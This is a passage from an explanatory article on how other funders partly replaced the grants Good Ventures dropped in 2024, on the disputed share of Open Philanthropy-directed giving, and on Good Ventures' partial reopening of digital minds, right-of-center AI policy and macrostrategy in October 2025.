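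These grants total about $2.5 million, or 7% of the round. Most of the rest went to AI work that Good Ventures had never ruled out. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), an Effective Altruism Forum post that sorted the 89 recipients by subject, reports that about 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

Some groups could also spend less than the headline amounts suggest. About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations were matching pledges, which SFF pays only if the recipient raises money from other donors. Applicants who agreed to a match got a boost in the algorithm. SFF wants the pledges to encourage other donors and make its grantees less dependent on it, which is a sensible aim after Good Ventures' withdrawal, but the condition is harder to meet for a group that has recently lost its main funder. Of FABRIC's $85,000, $75,000 was a matching pledge.

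In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund announced separate rounds for animal welfare and "human self-enhancement", which were related to two of the areas Good Ventures had left. Each round had its own expert recommenders and $2 million to $4 million from Tallinn. The animal welfare round was open to any approach to improving animals' welfare and did not exclude work on wild animals or shrimp. The self-enhancement round invited technical research, especially on raising human intelligence, and philosophical work on how people should use the results.

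To explain both rounds, SFF argued that how people treat animals now may affect how AI systems later treat all sentient beings, and that more intelligent humans would have a better chance of keeping pace with AI. It also wanted to support work that might not have been funded in its earlier rounds. It did not mention Good Ventures. SFF planned to announce the recipients by the end of November 2026.

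The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which pools donations for work on the long-run future, was poorly placed to replace the lost funding. Habryka listed it among the organizations he believed could no longer get money through Open Philanthropy. Lightcone never applied to the LTFF because Habryka had spent 10% to 20% of his time over five years as one of the fund's managers.

By 2026, donors could also give through a new program that uses the S-Process alongside SFF. *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, a LessWrong post by someone who had served as an SFF recommender four times, says the organizers expected to distribute about $20 million in their first round. Anyone giving away at least $100,000 that year could take part as a funder, choose whose evaluations to follow and bring in their own evaluators. Nonprofits, companies and individuals could apply. The program is roughly what Habryka had wanted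 Lightspeed to become, but because it is open to everyone, it may or may not send much money to the areas Good Ventures left.

### Open Philanthropy looks for other donors

Berger's June 2024 post invited other donors to get in touch, and he promised a lot more work to find them over the following months. One commenter read the invitation as an attempt to hand off the dropped work rather than an offer to continue it together. The commenter had also heard from former grantees that staff had less freedom to help them raise money than Berger's answer suggested, and thought there might have been a serious miscommunication.

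Open Philanthropy expanded its work with other donors. In December 2024 it hired its first director of partnerships, Liz Givens, who had spent two decades in fundraising and philanthropy. Berger said in March 2025 that donors could join a pooled fund, add money to an existing program, ask for advice on particular grants or get help choosing a cause. Open Philanthropy typically advised people who wanted recommendations for at least $1 million a year. Over the previous year, its staff had given dozens of donors recommendations for grants totaling tens of millions of dollars.

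The first pooled fund was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which raised $104 million to spend over four years on reducing lead poisoning. Its donors included the Gates Foundation and Good Ventures. Pooled funds let program officers make quick decisions, and grantees don't have to approach each donor separately.

This was a success, and Open Philanthropy became less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But it did nothing for organizations in the areas Good Ventures had closed, such as a summer camp or a shrimp charity, because lead poisoning was never one of those areas.

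Berger acknowledged one complication, fungibility. Suppose a new donor gives $100,000 to a safety group that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded. Good Ventures can then give the group $100,000 less and spend the money elsewhere, so the new donor is in effect funding Good Ventures' next choice. Berger wrote that Open Philanthropy did not yet have clear principles for dealing with this, beyond telling donors about the risk and any safeguards in each case.

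### The argument over 95%

Muehlhauser rejected Habryka's estimate that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, pointed to an example, and left the conversation. Judging by the figures in Habryka's reply, the example was the lead fund.

Habryka assumed that Good Ventures had put in about 20% of the lead fund, which left roughly $20 million a year from other donors. He credited Open Philanthropy with half of that, or $10 million a year, because many other people had been involved. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year on Open Philanthropy's advice, so other donors would need to give about $32 million a year to reach 5% of the total. That would take about three projects credited at $10 million each, and Habryka did not think there were three. If Open Philanthropy got full credit for the $20 million, other donors' share would still be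 only 3%.

According to the official figure, which Berger published four months later, other donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy "raised or directed" in 2024. That leaves 85% for Good Ventures, which seems to settle the matter in Muehlhauser's favor, although the two sides were probably counting different things.

If Good Ventures' $600 million was 85% of the total, other donors gave about $106 million. Their share of the lead fund over its four years was about $83 million. Subtracting that leaves $23 million, which is consistent with Berger's "tens of millions" of other recommendations. So the official figure probably includes all four years of money for the lead fund in the year Open Philanthropy raised it.

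| Way of counting | Other donors in 2024 | Good Ventures' share |
|---|---|---|
| All the lead money counted in 2024 | $106 million | 85% |
| Lead money spread over four years | $44 million | 93% |
| Spread over four years, with half credit for all of it | $22 million | 96% |

Habryka's number is defensible if one accepts his rule about credit, which he admitted choosing mostly because half is an obvious round number. Without that rule, his number was a little too high for 2024. Under the second way of counting, he would have won his bet that the share was above 90%, but under the first he would have lost it.

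None of these percentages is very informative for a group in a closed area, because most of the other donors' money was for lead poisoning. Such a group needed to know how much money was available for its own kind of work, and the only public estimate for any closed area was Muehlhauser's, for right-of-center AI policy. Outsiders can't calculate the amounts because Open Philanthropy's grants database generally leaves out grants by other donors.

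### Advice to donors after the cut

The forum user who had defended the withdrawal as a step toward "things working as they should" also argued that donors who believed in the dropped work could now do more good with each dollar, because the largest funder had left. The user thought many people should move a lot of their giving to projects that Open Philanthropy couldn't support because of its donors' preferences.

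Fungibility strengthens this advice, because Good Ventures was not going to fund new wild animal research in late 2024, so a gift to that area could not free up its money. The argument works only if the project is good and can't get money from Good Ventures. Small donors had trouble checking whether a project was ineligible because they had no list of the closed areas.

The user deliberately wrote "a lot" rather than "all" because it seemed uncooperative to leave Good Ventures to pay for everything it was still willing to fund. If other donors abandoned the groups that Good Ventures still funded, those groups would also become even more dependent on it, and another withdrawal would do more damage.

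For donors who did not want to choose projects themselves, the user suggested a fund that Open Philanthropy, or individual staff members, could spend at their own discretion. This would have let donors rely on the staff's judgment without accepting Good Ventures' preferences.

A LessWrong user proposed a "completion portfolio" for a rich donor willing to accept that the media would "call you an evil villain mastermind forever". It would fund rationality community building, macrostrategy, AI advocacy aimed at Republicans, and biotechnology such as intelligence enhancement. A second, left-leaning organization could fund work on wild animals, invertebrates and digital minds, along with more aggressive AI activism. The user thought even $10 million to $100 million would be a useful start, especially if the funders published their reasoning and later attracted larger donors.

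Splitting the closed areas among funders like this makes some sense, since someone who cares about shrimp may have no interest in Republican lawmakers. A donor who funded both would have the same trouble Moskovitz had, with many small areas that each need attention. But the split would have made each new funder easier to attack. The closest thing to this plan that a funder has announced is SFF's separate rounds for animals and human enhancement, but Tallinn pays for both, so they add new evaluators but no new donor.

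### Whether to use the same adviser

Habryka's doubts about new donors working through Open Philanthropy also apply to a discretionary fund, since its staff would still have to stay on good terms with Moskovitz. He also doubted that a second donor's money would solve Moskovitz's problem, because outsiders would struggle to tell who had funded which grant.

Moskovitz answered that a separate institution hadn't protected him either, as FTX had shown. He wanted different donors to pay for different areas through Open Philanthropy. He said this was already working with some donors and that, as far as he knew, he never interfered with them. But he conceded that the arrangement would fail if other donors didn't believe in it, or if the staff acted as though it weren't real.

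Habryka thought the FTX example supported his view. If other people's grants would reflect on Moskovitz whatever he did, the people making those grants should work somewhere he couldn't influence them. Habryka's point is about the staff's independence, and Moskovitz's is about his own reputation. A separate organization helps much more with independence than with reputation.

The lead-exposure fund shows that donors will trust Open Philanthropy in an uncontroversial area. That trust is harder to establish for grants Moskovitz would dislike. The best evidence that staff would recommend such grants is Muehlhauser's account of his team's right-of-center recommendations. Donors who worried that staff would not recommend them could turn to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which recommended funding beyond what Tallinn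 was giving.

### How much of the gap other donors filled

Good Ventures had been giving the six affected grantees with known grants a total of about $4.4 million a year. The Navigation Fund offered to sustain the two animal groups and New York University's wild animal program through 2026. That offer was worth about $3.2 million a year if it matched the old grants in full. SFF's 2025 grant to the Foundation for American Innovation was larger than the $423,500 exit grant it followed. SFF gave FABRIC $85,000, compared with an exit grant of $582,000. SPARC, which had received $180,000, is not on SFF's published list for that year.

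Other donors offered to replace about $3.7 million of the $4.4 million lost, or roughly 85%, not counting any amount beyond what each organization lost. Nearly all the shortfall was at the two youth camp organizations. This estimate is generous because the Navigation Fund's offer was non-binding and most of FABRIC's money was conditional. It also leaves out Lightcone, grantees who never spoke publicly, and the growth people had expected.

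| Area | Main support from other donors | How well it covered the loss | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals and invertebrates | Navigation Fund | Most existing grants, but not growth | To the end of 2026 |
| Digital minds | New York University's endowment; Longview and its partners | More than the known loss, but good projects still lacked money | The endowment is permanent; other grants are temporary |
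| Rationality community | SFF and individual donors | Enough for Lightcone to survive; little for the camps | One appeal or round at a time |
| Right-of-center AI policy | SFF; other donors advised by Open Philanthropy | More than the one known loss | One round at a time |
| Macrostrategy | SFF | No documented loss to compare | One round at a time |
| Human genetic engineering | SFF's 2026 self-enhancement round | No documented loss to compare | One round so far |

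Other funders could replace the money because Good Ventures' cut was small. No existing funder could have replaced Good Ventures across AI safety, since SFF's whole 2025 round was about 6% of what Good Ventures had given on Open Philanthropy's advice in 2023. But two or three rich people could cover the few million dollars needed for the closed areas, provided they liked the work. The camps had less success finding replacement funding.

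Very little of the replacement money was secure. SFF changes its recommenders every round, requires past grantees to reapply and warns them that earlier support doesn't guarantee more. Tallinn also gave less to organizations that Moskovitz had resumed funding. In 2026 SFF listed $671,000 from Tallinn for Lightcone, about half the 2025 figure, and $254,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, about a third of its 2025 figure. The S-Process may have been working as intended, since another dollar from Tallinn is worth less once someone else has contributed.

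## The partial reopening of October 2025 and the grants since

Good Ventures reopened some of the areas it left in 2024 before Moskovitz's name appeared on SFF's 2026 grants. Berger announced the reopening on October 1, 2025, in a comment under his original forum post. Twelve days later, another user reposted the comment for people who had missed it.

Berger wrote that Good Ventures was now open to supporting digital minds work that Open Philanthropy recommended. His staff had not yet decided which team should handle it or whether to invite applications publicly, and he promised to tell people in the field once they had.

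Work on digital minds was now eligible, but the change on right-of-center AI policy was less definite. Good Ventures would consider "a wider range" of recommendations there, which fits Muehlhauser's account that it had only ever excluded some kinds of this work. It would also consider "a couple other smaller areas"; Berger's only example was macrostrategy. For the time being, it would judge grants in right-of-center policy and the smaller areas case by case, so a conservative think tank could not assume its work was eligible.

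Berger did not consider any of this "a huge update", because Open Philanthropy was working more and more with other donors. He expected to be able to direct money to the most promising opportunities "whether or not they are a fit for Good Ventures".

That probably understates the change for digital minds. Longview was still trying to find about $2.5 million for projects it had already vetted, so another willing donor could have made a difference, especially one as large as Good Ventures. Berger's point fits AI policy better, because Open Philanthropy was telling applicants even before the reopening that more than 20 other philanthropists wanted to hear about grants to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

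### The areas Berger did not mention

Berger didn't mention rationality community building, wild animals, invertebrates or human genetic engineering. He referred to "a couple" of smaller areas but named only one, so at least one of these four may also have reopened.

Later statements do little to settle it. When Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, a staff member wrote in the forum post *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving* that the organization had no plans to narrow its giving and would keep funding groups that help the effective altruism community grow. The post does not discuss the rationality community, which Moskovitz had treated as a separate problem.

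Berger's next annual letter, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), praises the farm animal team at length without mentioning shrimp, insects or wild animals. That omission is poor evidence that those subjects were off limits, because the letter also doesn't mention digital minds, an area Good Ventures had definitely reopened. No known statement from Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving reopens the animal areas or human genetic engineering.

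### Digital minds: an open area without a known grant

Good Ventures is also not known to have made a grant for digital minds since the reopening. In its review of 2025, The Digital Minds Newsletter told readers looking for funding that Good Ventures "appears now open" to the field, but it did not name a recipient. Its writers work on digital minds and follow the funding closely, so they would probably have mentioned a large grant if they had known of one. But the review came out only a few months after Berger's comment, and a complicated grant can take six months or more.

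Berger's staff had been considering a public call for applications, but Longview issued one instead, with a deadline of July 24, 2026. Longview offered grants of roughly $50,000 to $2 million for applied work, including starting new organizations, as well as research fellowships and support for people who wanted to move into the field. Fellows whom Longview paid directly could get up to $150,000 a year, compared with $125,000 in the 2025 round. Longview thought the main obstacle was how few people worked on the subject.

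Longview's call does not identify the donors. Good Ventures could be one of them, since Coefficient Giving sometimes pays other grantmakers to choose grants and gave Longview some of its early operating support. Funding this research through Longview would also suit Moskovitz, who had preferred that another funder support and explain it, but this is speculation.

Coefficient Giving may also have had fewer people who could evaluate this work. Joe Carlsmith, a senior researcher there who had written about whether AI systems matter morally, left for Anthropic in 2025. Berger listed him among several long-serving staff working on big-picture AI strategy who left that year, and wrote that rebuilding a research team was a possible priority for 2026.

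A direct grant from Good Ventures should eventually appear in its *Grants Database*, which lists even very small grants, such as $12,545 in June 2025 for a workshop at a machine learning conference. A grant that passed through Longview might be listed only under Longview's name. Outsiders may also lose a second source, because Berger wrote in March 2025 that his organization might retire its own database, which was almost identical to Good Ventures'.

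The database also shows that a lack of money did not hold these grants back. In June 2025 alone, Good Ventures made at least 16 grants for AI safety and other catastrophic risks, worth about $56 million, more than twelve times what the six affected grantees with known grants had been getting in a year.

### Right-of-center AI policy and macrostrategy

A right-of-center policy group could apply through the AI governance call that Open Philanthropy had opened in 2024. In the call, Open Philanthropy described AI governance as a bipartisan issue and welcomed proposals "from across the political spectrum". The call closed on January 25, 2026, less than four months after the reopening. Coefficient Giving was pleased with the applications it had funded and planned to spend more on AI governance that year, but it wanted its staff to look for important gaps themselves. It said it expected to open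 more calls but did not say when.

This matters more for new groups than for established ones. A conservative think tank that already knows people at Coefficient Giving can write to them, while two former congressional staffers who want to start a group have to hope that a grantmaker finds them. Even while the call was open, it was not designed for very small groups, because Coefficient Giving usually wanted a first grant to be between $200,000 and $2 million a year and preferred to leave smaller grants to other funders. But Muehlhauser's team had long been looking for such groups, so it might well count them among the gaps.

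The best evidence of actual funding is a new grant to the Foundation for American Innovation. The foundation's exit grant in July 2024 was supposed to be its last, but it was among the groups that Moskovitz had resumed funding when SFF announced its 2026 grants. The new grant shows that Moskovitz was willing to support a right-of-center group again, but because it came through SFF, it doesn't show how he and Tuna respond when Coefficient Giving recommends such a group.

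The only evidence on macrostrategy is a clause in Berger's letter saying that Coefficient Giving could support such work "in some cases". He did not specify the cases, amounts or donors. He was sad to lose his strategy researchers but glad that they could now do that kind of work at organizations such as Forethought and METR, which tests how capable AI systems are. Forethought is the most likely recipient because Coefficient Giving was already recommending it, possibly to Good Ventures among other donors.

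These grants are much smaller than the growth in funding for areas that Good Ventures never left. Coefficient Giving spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024. That increase was about 25 times the yearly total for those six grantees.

### Moskovitz's money for Lightcone

Lightcone was the other notable group that Moskovitz had resumed funding through SFF. The grant does not prove that Good Ventures reopened rationality community building to grants. Moskovitz may have used money from outside Good Ventures, and he could support Lightcone's work on AI without wanting to pay for rationality camps or workshops. Coefficient Giving's staff may still be unable to recommend a grant to Lightcone.

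Habryka's description of a blacklist no longer fits Moskovitz's giving as a whole, though it may still fit Good Ventures. With the S-Process, Moskovitz doesn't have to evaluate grants himself, but he is still responsible for them. SFF published his name next to the grants, so anyone who dislikes a speaker at Lighthaven can now blame him with more justification than in 2024. He presumably knew that and accepted it.

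### Whether Coefficient Giving can fund what Good Ventures refuses

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy had operated "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name*. A group that Good Ventures refused to fund had little reason to approach Open Philanthropy. The new name, Coefficient Giving, was meant to signal that the organization works for many donors, and such a group now needs to know whether one of them can fund it.

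In the essay announcing the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had turned its program areas into funds that several donors can pay into. It said it also prepares lists of possible grants for donors who want to make each decision themselves, particularly in areas where it thinks the field needs a wider range of funders. The lists are more useful than the funds to a group in a closed area. For example, Coefficient Giving could put a shrimp charity on the list of a donor who cares about shrimp, and Good Ventures would not have to approve anything.

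It also began inviting donors who wanted to give more than $250,000 a year, down from the usual minimum of $1 million it had mentioned in March. A few such donors could make a big difference to a small field. The partnerships team, which would have to find them, grew from two people to ten during the year.

The pooled funds are less certain to help. None of the funds Coefficient Giving has described is specifically for digital minds, wild animals or the rationality community. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for "cross-cutting and foundational" work, which could plausibly include macrostrategy. Eli Rose, who thought LessWrong had been good for AI safety, helps run that fund. But if most of a fund's money comes from Good Ventures, its staff still have to work within Good Ventures' preferences, unless they set aside some of the other donors' money for grants Good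 Ventures won't make.

Other donors supplied more than $200 million of the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. Good Ventures supplied about four fifths of the total, so its refusal was still a serious problem for most applicants. The other donors also had their own priorities. The first two big shared funds were for reducing lead poisoning and for economic growth, and neither could fund a summer camp. Coefficient Giving accepted that partners might divide their money among its funds differently than its staff would.

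More donors could even make it harder to fund strange ideas. Berger warned in his letter that growth and work with other donors would create a "somewhat appropriate" temptation to be more cautious, but he wanted Coefficient Giving to keep making bets that seem weird. A funder trying to attract a cautious donor might, for example, decide not to fund work on insect welfare.

A group that Good Ventures refuses can still get funded, but only if the staff believe in the work enough to investigate it without expecting Good Ventures to pay, and then find another funder. Berger's promise that they can do this is more credible than in June 2024, when he had little outside money to offer. But there is no public example of a group in a closed area that got money this way after Good Ventures turned it down.

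### Possible reasons for the reversal

Berger did not explain why Good Ventures had changed its mind, and neither founder has publicly done so. Everything that follows is inference.

Both Tuna and Berger had come to take AI more seriously. In *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, a 2026 interview with Stanford University's philanthropy center, Stanford PACS, Tuna said that for most of her time as a philanthropist she had cared most about global health. She had been glad that others worked on AI safety but had not fully shared their urgency. As AI kept improving, she said, the urgency "became very real to me, too". Berger wrote that people who expected very advanced AI soon had made better predictions than he had.

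This would explain why the areas Berger named all had some connection to AI or the long-run future, and why shrimp were not among them. It is less convincing for digital minds. Moskovitz had turned that area down because AI safety already took up all his attention, and greater urgency about safety could have left him with even less to spare.

He may simply have faced a smaller burden. Berger had predicted in June 2024 that more donors would reduce the time and energy Good Ventures had to spend, and by October 2025 there were more of them. In digital minds, *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* had shown that three other funders were prepared to go first. The subject had also become more respectable, so a funder entering the field in late 2025 would have looked less eccentric than one entering in early 2024. According to the same post, 22 of the 123 pages in Anthropic's published assessment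 of Claude 4 dealt with whether the model might matter morally.

But the Navigation Fund had already funded work on wild animals and invertebrates too, and Berger did not announce a return to those areas. The most likely reason for the difference is that Moskovitz had accepted the moral case for digital minds but not the case for funding work on insects.

In her interview, Tuna also seemed to express more trust in the staff than Moskovitz had in 2024. She said she had changed her mind most about the importance of letting the people who understand a subject best set the direction, even when it leads to work she finds less intuitive. She was talking about AI safety in general, and Moskovitz may not agree with her about every kind of grant. If he does, case-by-case decisions on conservative think tanks would take him much less effort than they did in 2024.

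A simpler explanation for the right-of-center grants is political. Republicans had controlled the White House and both houses of Congress since January 2025, so a donor who wanted any federal AI policy needed people Republicans would listen to.
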